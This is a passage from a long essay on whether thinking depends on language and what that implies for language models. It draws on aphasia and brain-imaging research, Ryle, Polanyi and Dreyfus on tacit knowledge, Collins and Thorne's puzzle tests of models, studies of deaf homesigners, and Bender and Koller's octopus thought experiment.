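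Kean and colleagues accept few of these experiments as evidence. Any second task is distracting, so a study needs to compare the verbal distraction with a wordless one of equal difficulty, and many studies don't. Researchers also need to show that the wordless distraction works by checking that it makes people worse at something else. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* adds that researchers use many different verbal distraction tasks and that choosing between them is not straightforward.

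They also object that repeating a syllable mainly occupies areas that plan speech movements. These areas lie outside the language network and do not respond to meaning. The objection is fair against anyone who uses the experiments to show that people think in grammatical sentences. But an inner voice may still help people think, which is closer to the claim by Baldo and colleagues, who say that language supports reasoning but do not call it indispensable. Kean and colleagues in turn allow that words can help as digits and diagrams do, by letting a person set down part of a problem while working on the rest. The two groups therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

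### Seventeen more language areas

The claim that the language network is silent is only as accurate as the map of the network. In July 2026, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported that Agata Wolna, Fedorenko and others had reanalyzed scans of 772 people, using a less strict statistical threshold to look for weaker responses to language. They found 17 further areas, together making up about 5% of the brain. Some are far from the traditional language areas, including parts of the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cerebellum.

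Three of the areas in the cerebellum also responded to some tasks without language. Fedorenko suggests that such areas may combine information from different systems. Language is therefore less clearly separated from the rest of thought in some parts of the brain than in the five core areas where Kean and colleagues measured the response to logic.

S.A. and G.S. were probably not reasoning with language areas outside the damaged region. They could not understand a sentence about a diver and a dolphin with the language areas they had left, so they could hardly have used those areas to reason in sentences. The finding matters more for the scanning studies, which would have to cover the newly found areas too before anyone could conclude that no part of the brain's language system takes part in logic.

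### From brains to language models

Mahowald and colleagues apply this picture of the brain to language models. In people, the language network supplies formal competence, and other networks supply most of what functional competence requires. In an argument first published in 2023, about the models of that time, they said that training a model to predict the next word gives it formal competence but not necessarily functional competence.

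The models they examined fitted this view well. One small model, trained on about as many words as a child hears, scored 86% on a grammar test on which people score 89%. Models also used phrases such as "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly, but had trouble drawing conclusions from them, such as that improving the syntax will improve the semantics. Their reasoning was inconsistent and often needed extra training. Their internal activity even resembled the language network's, in that researchers could use it to predict how the network would respond to new sentences. Mahowald told The New York Times (2024) that fluent, grammatical text may or may not have coherent thought behind it.

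The evidence that language models reason poorly is now mostly out of date. A model that wins gold medals at mathematical olympiads has abilities beyond good grammar. Mahowald and colleagues could reply that the gains came from specialised training rather than from predicting text, and they did warn readers to distinguish the two. But how a model acquired the ability to reason gives no grounds for denying that the finished model has it.

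The resemblance to the language network is also weaker evidence than it appears. It shows that a model contains the kind of information the network uses, but the model could also contain much more, as a whole human brain does.

Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, drew a much bolder conclusion in a November 2025 essay for the technology site The Verge, excerpted at length in beSpacific's *Large language mistake*. Riley argues that language models model language, that human thinking is largely independent of language, and that we therefore have little reason to expect better language modelling to produce intelligence that equals or surpasses ours. He describes the models as "simply tools that emulate the communicative function of language". According to Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, he also points out that people who have lost language can still reason.

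Kean interprets her own results more cautiously than Riley does. She says that models convincingly simulate some kinds of human reasoning, and that comparing them with the brain might help people design future models. In their paper, she and her colleagues ask whether the separation of language and logic is inevitable because the two tasks are so different, or an accident of evolution. If it is an accident, a machine that developed differently need not have the same separation.

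### Why text can carry thought

Riley draws conclusions about what a system can learn from text based on where thinking happens in the brain. A Substack essay in reply, *The Larger Language Mistake*, objects that the location of thinking does not determine what can be learned from text. Fedorenko and colleagues write that language reflects human thought, and a reflection has to correspond in some way to what it reflects. So even if language and thought use separate brain systems, language can still contain a lot of information about thought.

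Suppose one department of a large firm writes the letters and another does the accounts. The letter writers may be hopeless at arithmetic, but their letters contain figures that the accountants worked out. Now suppose an outsider has to predict the next word or number in thousands of these letters. When a letter says "You ordered 17 boxes at £24 each and owe a total of", the outsider will do best by learning to multiply, and so will learn something about accounts from the letters.

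Training rewards a language model for predicting text, not for behaving like the human language network, and people use their whole brains to write text. In a person, other brain regions can do the reasoning. A model has no equivalent of those regions unless its developers attach other programs, so any reasoning that improves its predictions has to happen inside the model. Mahowald and colleagues concede much of this. They write that people convey so much of their common sense and scientific knowledge through language that a model can learn it from language, even though such knowledge is not itself linguistic.

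This means a model would benefit from learning to reason but, like the argument from compression, it does not prove that the model reasons. Text may also leave out much of what people know, as Riley argues. Whether it does depends on how much of intelligence people can put into words. These are questions about models and texts, so scanning people's brains while they solve puzzles can't settle them.

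Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, object to the same step for different reasons. They do not think that language models have even formal competence, yet they also reject the argument from aphasia, because a separation in damaged adult brains does not show that language and thought develop separately in a child. They also find it unclear on what basis people and models can be compared at all. Their point about development is particularly awkward for Riley, because training a model from nothing is more like a child's development than like brain damage in an adult, and the evidence that language and thought are separate is weakest for childhood.

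### Thought without language, and language without thought

The argument has a more basic gap. S.A. and G.S. could think without language, but this does not show that a model could be fluent without thinking, as with the imaginary chess player who had a stroke.

Riley also argues that a person without language can still reason, form beliefs and fall in love, whereas a language model without language is nothing. *The Larger Language Mistake* answers that the same is true of a brain without neural activity. Any system stops working when it loses the only medium it works in, whatever it was doing in that medium.

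The scans of people solving puzzles have the same limitation. They show that the language network is quiet while people reason, but not that the reasoning networks are quiet while people converse. Descartes's view that conversation requires reasoning also appears in two of the leading statements of the separation view. Kean and colleagues say that producing and understanding language necessarily require knowledge and reasoning as well as the core language system, and Mahowald and colleagues say that an average conversation calls on all the abilities behind functional competence.

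Fedorenko and colleagues have some evidence for the other direction. The multiple demand network, which is active when people solve puzzles, does not respond to language as such, and neither does the network that people use to think about other minds. So some language processing happens without much help from either. But experiments on the language network use sentences such as "A girl is playing in the sand", which take almost no reasoning to understand. Such sentences are closer to the small talk in the Turing test games than to an examiner's questions about a sonnet. To show that someone can sustain the harder kind of conversation with little intellect, researchers would need people who speak fluently but reason poorly, or a model whose inner workings showed that it was fluent without reasoning.

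## The view that much of intelligence cannot be put into words

A language model learns from what people have written, so it can miss whatever they haven't written down. Cyclists, cooks and surgeons do things they would struggle to explain. If intelligence consists largely of such abilities, a program could train on every book and web page and still lack much of it. Several thinkers held versions of this view long before language models existed, but they disagreed about why such abilities are hard to put into words.

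### Ryle's regress

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that a statement is true. Many philosophers had assumed that a person acts intelligently by first thinking of a suitable rule and then following it. Ryle argued that this would make intelligent action impossible:

1. Assume that to do anything intelligently, a person must first consult a rule about how to do it.
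2. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player may think of a useful rule, or of one that has nothing to do with the position on the board.
3. So to consult the first rule intelligently, the player must consult a second rule, about which rules to consult.
4. Consulting the second rule intelligently requires a third, and so on without end.
5. The player would therefore never get round to moving. But people do play chess intelligently, so the assumption is false.

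Ryle compared this to borrowing: if nobody had any money to begin with, nobody could get a loan.

Ryle also distinguished knowing a rule from being able to apply it. A weak chess player might memorise every rule and maxim a strong player can teach him and still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to follow it. A further maxim about when to use the others would only give him one more to apply. Ryle took a similar case from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. His teacher tells him that the conclusion is true if the premises are, and he accepts this too, but he still can't see that it follows.

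Ryle's regress argument has a well-known weakness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* traces to Carl Ginet. Someone leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, but she doesn't consider this fact or decide to use it. If knowledge of facts can guide people automatically, the regress never starts. Ryle's defenders might answer that using a fact always takes know-how, but then using know-how might take further know-how, and Ryle's own view would lead to a regress.

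So the regress refutes the idea that people must consciously consult a rule before every intelligent act, and perhaps little else. The weak chess player is harder to explain away, because he knows all the statements but lacks the skill.

Ryle thought that skill can, in principle, be described in words. He wrote that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he cited the cookery writer Mrs Beeton as someone who turned a practice into written rules. But he argued that the cooking came before the recipes, and that reciting recipes doesn't make anyone a good cook.

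### Polanyi's cyclist and Dreyfus's pilots

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, went further than Ryle. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote that there are "things that we know but cannot tell", and riding a bicycle was one of his main examples. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and the resulting curve holds the bicycle up. Polanyi had given the physics in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). The radius of the curve has to be roughly v²/(g tan θ), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of lean. At a lean of 5 degrees, the radius has to be about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 7 metres at half that speed.

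Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and some are completely wrong about how they stay upright, but they still ride well. Someone who has learnt the formula but never ridden will fall off, because she can't yet turn it into movements of her arms.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small movements that she doesn't notice. If she concentrates on the movements, she wobbles. Polanyi also cited experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some with an electric shock. People came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked which syllables came before a shock, they named the wrong ones.

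The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied similar ideas to computers. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages from novice to expert. Novices follow explicit rules, whereas experts see what a situation calls for and do it. One of their examples came from the US Air Force, where instructors taught new pilots to scan their instruments in a fixed order and believed they did this themselves. When psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes in simulated flights, they found that the instructors didn't follow the rule and instead scanned differently in different situations.

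The brothers concluded that a computer would not become an expert by following the rules that experts recite, since these are often rules for beginners. This was a good criticism of the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. It is much weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples and don't need anyone to state the rules.

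### Mathematicians who thought without words

Some mathematicians also reported working without words, which suggests that wordless thinking is not limited to physical skills such as cycling and flying. For *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard questioned mathematicians working in America. Nearly all said they thought in vague images and avoided both words and exact symbols.

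Hadamard described the mental images he had for Euclid's proof that for any prime number, such as 11, there is a larger one. The proof multiplies all the primes up to 11 and adds 1. None of those primes divides the result without a remainder, so its prime factors are larger than 11. Hadamard pictured the primes up to 11 as a confused mass, their product as a point some way off, and the product plus 1 as another point just beyond it.

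Albert Einstein wrote to Hadamard that words "do not seem to play any role in my mechanism of thought". He said he combined images, some visual and some muscular, and searched laboriously for words only later. George Pólya was an exception. He told Hadamard that the decisive idea often came to him together with a well-chosen word or phrase.

People can be wrong about how they think, as the flying instructors were, so these reports are weak evidence on their own, but they fit the finding that S.A. and G.S., the two men with severe aphasia, could still discover rules. Hadamard's and Einstein's thinking may have been wordless, but they published their results in words and symbols that readers could follow and check. A model trained on published proofs gets the arguments without the images. Models now solve new olympiad problems, so such images are evidently not the only way to find a proof.

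### The reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that

In 2001, the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that Ryle's contrast between knowing how and knowing that was false. One of their main arguments came from grammar. "Mary knows where her piano is" means that Mary knows a true answer to the question "Where is her piano?" "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form, so it should mean that she knows a true answer to the question "How could she play it?" On this account, there is some way of playing the piano that Mary knows is a way for her to play.

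An obvious problem is that people can know such an answer and still lack the skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a swimming instructor who points to a swimmer and tells a learner, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The learner correctly believes this, but she would still drown if someone threw her into the pool.

Stanley and Williamson answer that the learner doesn't know this truth under a "practical mode of presentation". Philosophers had long accepted that one person can think of the same thing in different ways. A man may know that the masked thief on a security video is tall without knowing that his neighbour is tall, even if his neighbour is the thief. Likewise, she thinks of the way to swim as the one the instructor pointed at, whereas a swimmer thinks of it in a practical way.

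Critics find the idea of a practical mode of presentation obscure, and some suspect that "practical" just means "in the way of someone who knows how". Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that such modes don't solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations the machine can already carry out. "Make a roux, then add milk" does the same for a cook who can already make a roux. On Pavese's account, anyone who has the practical representation also has the ability, so a sentence can't supply the representation to someone who can't perform the basic operations.

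The argument from grammar also depends on the language. Russian has a separate verb, *umet'*, for being able to do something, and a Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano but can't play. Defenders of the argument reply that "knows how to play" here means knowing how people in general play.

Stanley and Williamson classify knowing how to swim as knowledge of a truth. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that writing can pass on a skill, because reading a statement of that truth wouldn't keep a learner afloat.

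### Three meanings of "cannot be put into words"

People who say that an ability cannot be put into words may mean that nobody has described it, that the person who has it can't describe it, or that nobody ever could. These claims have different consequences for a system trained on text.

| Meaning | Example | Would this keep the ability out of a text-trained system? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has stated it yet | An unrecorded trick for building a laser | Only until someone writes it down or the system works it out |
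| Its possessor cannot state it | A native speaker's grammar; a cyclist's balance | Not if it leaves enough traces in text, as grammar does and balance hardly does |
| Nobody could ever state it | Perhaps some judgements about what matters in a field | Only if it leaves no usable traces in text either |

The laser example comes from *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), by Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades studying how scientists work, and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist. Early builders of the TEA laser often placed its heavy capacitor on the bench, as the circuit diagram suggested, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group hung the capacitor upside down above the laser, which shortened one of the wires. Many of them didn't know why this mattered. It became widely understood only later that a long wire had too much inductance,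 a resistance to rapid changes in current. A language model could have learnt the trick from the later papers but not from the early ones.

Grammar is an example of the second meaning. Few English speakers could say what is wrong with "a days", but they follow the rule, so language models can learn it from ordinary sentences. Chess players can't always say why a move looks right, but published games record the moves, and a network can learn from them. Text contains very little about how cyclists move their handlebars from one moment to the next, but if someone published those movements as columns of numbers, a network could learn from them too.

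The third meaning is hard to define precisely. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) distinguish tacit knowledge that a new question would bring out from knowledge that disappears when someone spells it out. They compare the second kind to Polanyi's example of a pianist who falters when he attends to his fingers. But an observer could film the pianist and describe what his fingers do, so the example doesn't show that nobody could put the pianist's knowledge into words.

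Face recognition is a better candidate for an ability that can't be put into words. Polanyi noted that any description of a person fits millions of others, and that the British police built likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, but these gave only a rough guide. Chuma and colleagues describe a commercial webcam system that turns each face into a set of numbers that nobody can interpret. If a list of numbers counts as putting something into words, anything a computer does can be put into words. If only statements that people can understand count, the system acquired an ability that can't be put into words.

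So a neural network may be able to learn an ability that is unsayable in all three senses. Whether the training material contains traces of the ability matters more than whether it can be put into words. A lack of limbs is also a separate issue, because a pianist who loses her arms can no longer play but, on one common view, still knows how.

### Browning and LeCun on the limits of text

*AI and the limits of language*, first published in Noema magazine in 2022, makes the best-known argument that text leaves too much out. Jacob Browning, a philosopher, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, say that every way of representing the world captures some things easily and others badly. Language is good at naming objects and their relations but bad at conveying irregular shapes, brushwork and the movements that surfing requires. Pictures have different limits, since nobody can draw "either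 Picasso or Twombly". A musical score is different from a recording, and both are different from being able to play the piece.

They conclude that a model trained on language alone gains a shallow understanding of everything and will never approach human intelligence, however long it trains. They compare this understanding to a mirror, which can reflect almost anything and seems deep but is only a centimetre thick.

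Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that a model could explain long division but not do it, and that it lost track of a conversation after about a paragraph. Current models do far harder mathematics and can work with very long documents. The examples were also poor evidence of what text leaves out, because long division and conversation can both take place entirely in text.

Their general point about shapes and movements is stronger. However, developers now train many leading models on images and sound as well as text, so "language alone" no longer describes them. Browning and LeCun accept that neural networks hold their knowledge as know-how and are very good at picking up patterns that people find hard to express. Their objection is therefore to the training material, and better material could resolve it.

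### Talking like a practitioner

Collins argues that a person can master the language of a craft without being able to practise it. He calls this mastery interactional expertise. A good sports journalist, for example, may discuss tactics fluently with players but be very bad at playing the sport.

Collins tested this idea on himself. He had spent years among physicists who look for gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space), but he was not a physicist. In an experiment he reported in 2006, one of these physicists asked seven questions about the field, and Collins and another physicist each answered them. Nine researchers in the field then compared the two sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell which set was the physicist's, and the other two mistook Collins's answers for the physicist's.

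In related games, colour-blind people pretended in typed messages to see colours normally, while people with normal colour vision pretended to be colour-blind. Judges found it much harder to detect the pretenders who really were colour-blind. Collins's explanation is that colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colours, whereas other people rarely hear anyone discuss colour blindness.

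These results count both for and against language models. They suggest that people can gain a good deal of practical understanding through language, even without the relevant experience. But good answers to a practitioner's questions don't prove that someone can do the practitioner's job, and Collins was not asked to build a detector.

Collins and Thorne think that models still lack the years of conversation that Collins had inside an expert group. He once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked their whole method, and asked whether they would follow it up. They said no. Collins and Thorne list eight reasons, including that the physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, and that the paper was typical of cranks who reject relativity. They argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to one another, in groups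 that models can't join.

Yet the physicists themselves gave seven of those eight reasons, so they could put much of this knowledge into words even though it was unwritten. It may be harder to say exactly how obscure a journal has to be before a busy physicist can ignore it. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might derive similar criteria from written sources, for instance from how rarely anyone cites fringe journals.

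### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tried to show this dependence on written material with a new version of the famous Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game show contestant chooses among three doors, one with a car behind it and two with goats. The contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to B, which has a two in three chance of hiding the car, while A has only one in three.

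In 2023, Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a variant of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. It still recommended switching, even though the contestant could see where the car was. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to online discussion of the puzzle or corrections by developers, rather than to better reasoning.

To test their explanation, they needed a puzzle that nobody had discussed, so in April 2025 they asked 20 models about survivors of an apocalypse who play the game with a car and two goats in boxes. All 20 recommended switching. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but only in passing. Claude's answer referred to limited resources before adding that "the math remains the same".

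Collins and Thorne also obtained replies from 14 people and used ten. All ten said that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. In that case the contestant should keep box A, which has a two in three chance of containing a goat. One person suggested switching to box C, where the goat was already in view.

The comparison between people and models was not quite equal. The researchers had just explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, which made the apocalypse stand out as the change, whereas the models received only the new question. The "all ten" figure also excludes four of the 14 replies. The researchers discarded two because they gave an answer without an explanation and two because they disputed the original solution.

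Collins and Thorne mention another explanation, which is that models can fail because there is so much text about a familiar puzzle that they give its standard answer and ignore what is new. GPT-4o, for example, gave a 50% chance that a cat was alive even though it was already dead when it was put in the box, apparently because the question resembled Schrödinger's thought experiment. A model that makes this mistake may still have learned that dead cats stay dead. Similarly, the models in the apocalypse test had surely been trained on plenty of text about hungry survivors and the uses of goats, but they failed to connect it to the puzzle.

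Another of Collins's own trials is also hard to reconcile with his and Thorne's conclusion that models fail as soon as a question is new. He gave ChatGPT a puzzle in which goats were hidden in opaque boxes, but a contestant could tell where they were because they had defecated on their way in. ChatGPT answered perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how. They expect models to solve the apocalypse puzzle too once people have written about it. If so, later success at that puzzle won't show who is right.

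### Frontier science and new language

Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), applies the same idea to discovery. He accepts that computers can make real discoveries in closed domains such as games, mathematics and protein folding, where people have already agreed on the rules or the data. In other sciences, researchers first have to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result. In the 1980s, people claimed that the program BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but it worked from data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to establish them from raw observations.

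Collins thinks computers struggle with such work because human intelligence belongs to groups rather than individual brains, just as English belongs to the community that speaks it. According to the introduction to his essay, scientists need a community that can invent new language for unforeseen problems.

A model can easily coin a term, but Collins has something harder in mind, because a new term becomes part of a science only when other scientists find it useful and adopt it. That depends partly on whether they listen to whoever proposed it, so a model's failure to change how physicists talk could reflect its social position as much as its intelligence. Collins and Thorne also concede that developers could one day place a model inside an expert group, where it might learn from speech as Collins did. They consider this potentially dangerous, since nobody would control what the model absorbed,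 and they think the model would first need something like a general training in physics. These practical obstacles are serious, but they don't show that a machine could never overcome them.

Even in closed domains, discovery may rely on something that nobody can state. Polanyi thought that recognising a promising problem takes a tacit sense of where its solution lies. The computer scientist Herbert Simon replied that it takes only a way to generate candidates and a test for recognising a correct one. Chuma and colleagues point out that systems such as AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs, support Simon only in part. A program checks each finished proof by exact rules, but a neural network guides the search by criteria that nobody can put into words.

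### Knowledge in the weights

If a network's preferences cannot be put into words, then models have tacit knowledge. The philosopher Céline Budding defends a version of this claim in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), using Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. On this account, tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A traditional program has explicit knowledge if it looks up the stored sentence "Paris is the capital of France". A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers happen to fit the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform equally well to a rule about pointed ears and one about slit pupils, so its answers alone don't show which it uses.

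Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense requires an internal structure that represents something and causes many related answers. A model has only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no list of sentences to consult. Budding's main evidence is an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris so that it pointed to Berlin. The model's answers to other questions then changed to match, including one that placed the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. A single structure therefore seemed to cause many related answers.

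This answers the claim that a system trained on sentences can only store sentences, but it doesn't answer Polanyi, because the location of the Eiffel Tower is easy to put into words. Budding shows that models can hold knowledge in a tacit form, but not that they have the knowledge that people hold tacitly, such as how to balance a bicycle. She also distinguishes knowledge that is tacit because an outsider needs special tools to find it from knowledge that nobody could describe even in principle. The Eiffel Tower case is the first kind.

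Models' skill at a task can also exceed or fall short of their ability to explain it correctly. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had models improve the settings of a compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) and the settings for training a neural network. He compared how well their changes worked with how well their explanations matched what was happening. In the task that gave them little information about the causes of success, the models scored 31 percentage points higher on effective action than on correct explanation. In the task that gave them much more information, they scored 30 points higher on explanation. The explanations sounded equally coherent in both tasks.

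The figures are rough, because there were only two tasks and the margin of error puts the combined 61-point gap anywhere from 33 to 91 points. But they show both mismatches Ryle and Polanyi described in people. A model that diagnoses a problem correctly but can't fix it resembles the chess player who recites every maxim and loses, while one that finds good settings but gives the wrong reason resembles a cyclist with a mistaken theory of balance. A fluent explanation is therefore unreliable evidence of a practical skill, and a bad one doesn't show that the skill is missing.

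## The view that learning language builds general intellect

In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue that learning language is part of what makes a child or a neural network intelligent. Turing expected a machine to converse well once it was intelligent enough, and they suggest that this may be the wrong way round.

The idea goes back at least to Charles Darwin, who wrote in 1871 that nobody can carry on a long and complex train of thought without words, any more than a long calculation without figures. In the 1930s the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described how young children talk aloud to themselves while they work on a problem. He argued that this talk later becomes silent and helps them direct their own thinking. Daniel Dennett suggested in 1996 that a mind with language might be so different from one without it that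 "calling them both minds is a mistake".

### Ready-made abstractions

A child who learns the word "alibi" acquires a category that she would probably never have invented. A train ticket, a restaurant bill and a cousin's testimony are very different things, but each can show that a suspect was somewhere else. Someone once had to recognise that this was a useful category, and people who learn the word don't have to work it out for themselves.

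According to Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, every language contains thousands of such abstractions, which are much easier to learn than to invent. A word also lets a person treat a complicated idea as a single item and combine it with others, as in "a forged alibi". They conclude that human intelligence comes less from the power of individual brains than from language and the rest of culture, which many people built up over generations.

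People who hold this view also use it to explain the success of language models. A model that predicts text learns from material in which people have already picked out what matters. It also starts without abilities that many researchers thought a learner needed before it could learn a language, such as recognizing that "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" consist of the same parts, or working out what a speaker is hinting at, and develops them as it trains on text.

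### A stolen bicycle

In *Language and Thought* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild starts by observing that only AI systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects and combine what they know about them. Other neural networks have learnt to recognise faces or play Go without any language, but each is good at only one kind of task.

He attributes this to how little data language needs. Suppose someone steals his bicycle from outside his office. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a poor video call, takes up about 12 million. The video shows much more, including what the thief looks like, but nearly all of it is irrelevant if he only wants to know whether he has to walk home.

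Text is also much easier to predict than video, because there are far fewer possible next words than possible next frames, and most differences between frames don't matter. A system that learns from video has to discover for itself that a broken lock is important and moving leaves are not, whereas in text, the writer has already chosen what to include. Language can also describe almost anything, which matters because compactness alone is not enough. Chess notation is compact too, but it can only describe chess.

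The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that such compression is useful only for communication. He reasoned that people speak slowly, but the parts of a brain can exchange huge amounts of information, so a thinker has no need to be brief. Rothschild replies that compression also makes it easier to draw conclusions.

His claim is more moderate than Dennett's. Animals and infants reason about objects, causes and other agents without words, so he holds only that language makes some reasoning much easier. He also notes that a model learns a language and an enormous number of facts at the same time, so it is uncertain which of the two makes it good at reasoning. If it is the facts, another medium that conveyed them as efficiently might work just as well, although nobody has found one that covers so many subjects.

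### Counting without number words

If words supply abstractions, people who grow up without a language should lack some abstractions. Exact numbers are a good test. The Pirahã of the Amazon have no words for exact numbers and often can't match one set of objects with another of the same size. But their way of life may give them little reason to count, so the missing words may not be the cause of this difficulty.

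In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua, where people use exact numbers every day. They could not hear Spanish and had never had the chance to learn a sign language, so they communicated through their own gestures, known as homesign. They had jobs, recognised money, and did as well as their hearing siblings and friends at mentally rotating shapes.

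The researchers compared these homesigners with four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language. Each person did six number-matching tasks, such as laying out as many poker chips as the researcher had, or knocking on her fist as many times as she had knocked on theirs.

| Group | Correct for 1 to 3 items | Correct for more than 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 93% | 33% |
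| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 100% | 91% |
| Users of American Sign Language | 100% | 94% |

The homesigners' wrong answers were usually close. One homesigner described a pen of ten sheep by holding up nine fingers. Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) relate this pattern to two number systems that, on one influential theory, people share with other animals. One tracks up to three things exactly, and the other estimates larger quantities.

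The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact size, even though they had no reliable way to find out what it was. A researcher put up to 20 objects in a box and showed the number on her fingers. She then either changed the number, for example by taking one object out, or did something that left it the same, such as stirring the objects. The homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time when the number was the same and never when it was different.

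The comparison groups make it unlikely that deafness or a lack of schooling caused the difficulty. But the homesigners may have needed only a way of counting, rather than a whole language. Spaepen and colleagues think that tallies, written numerals or an abacus might also be enough. Exact number may also be an unusually favourable case for Lupyan's view, since almost everyone learns to count from other people rather than inventing a way to do it.

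### Predicting a mistake

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, asked whether decades of watching other people are enough for someone to learn that a person can believe something false. They tested four homesigners, eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling, and six deaf people who as children had helped to create Nicaraguan Sign Language at a school in Managua.

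A story about beliefs would have required language, so the participants first fell for two tricks. They chose a plate of four biscuits over a plate of two, then discovered that the four were fake. They also opened a matchbox and found a key instead of matches. A newcomer then faced the same tricks, and the participants earned a small reward each time they correctly predicted what he would do. Participants who understood that he would be fooled should have predicted that he would choose the four fake biscuits.

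| Trick | Homesigners who passed | Nicaraguan signers who passed | Spanish speakers who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake biscuits | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Key in the matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners passed related tests that did not involve beliefs. They knew what a person on the other side of the table could see. They also knew that a photograph of a duck would still show the duck after someone had put a toy truck in the duck's place. In the trick tasks they always made the same mistake, predicting that the newcomer would choose what they themselves now knew to be right.

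Gagne and Coppola conclude that people need language, education or both to develop an understanding of false beliefs. The result fits that conclusion but is weak evidence for it. Half of the Spanish speakers failed the biscuit task after a lifetime of using language. If the homesigners had the same even chance of passing, all four would still fail about one time in 16. Gagne and Coppola also mention that homesigners might show more understanding in a test that only tracks where they look. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they don't, and so may assume that hearing researchers know more than they do.

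They cite better evidence from an earlier study by Pyers and Senghas. Deaf people who had learnt Nicaraguan Sign Language from its first signers used more verbs for mental states than the first signers and did better on tests of false belief. The verbs may not be the reason, since the later signers also had the benefit of learning from people who already signed.

Other findings count against a broad version of the view. *Disentangling Pantomime From Early Sign in a New Sign Language* describes 100 profoundly deaf people in São Tomé and Príncipe, aged 4 to 25, who did not attend school and had no common language. Psychologists tested them with Raven's matrices and a figure test, and all of those tested had average or above-average nonverbal intelligence. In an ordinary group some people would score below average, so these participants may not have been typical. The psychologists also gave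 the tests to check for other disabilities, not to measure the effects of language. Even so, the scores are hard to explain if all abstract reasoning depends on learning a language. They also contrast with those of Chelsea, who first encountered language at 32 and did badly on the matrix puzzles about relations.

Researchers can't deprive children of language, but they can teach adults new things and vary only the words. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten cite experiments in which people learnt a category more easily when it had a name, or when its parts were easy to name. Because the participants' other experience was the same, the words must have made the difference. However, these people had used language all their lives, so the experiments show that words help people learn categories, but not that language gave them their general intellect.

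### The octopus on the telegraph cable

A model trained only on text never sees the things the text describes. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model therefore cannot learn about the world. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages along an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it eventually learns to predict how each person will reply. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself.

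The octopus can reply well enough as long as the islander only wants to chat. When she describes a coconut catapult she has designed, it can congratulate her, because congratulations suit many messages. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out a useful answer.

Bender and Koller distinguish the form of a message, such as its letters or signals, from its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between the form and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, because the signals don't contain it.

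Current models can give sensible advice about bears, so the argument fails as a prediction about what such systems can say. The octopus learned from only two people's messages, whereas language models train on field guides, survival manuals and many stories about people in danger. Bender and Koller could still reply that a model produces the right words without knowing what they refer to.

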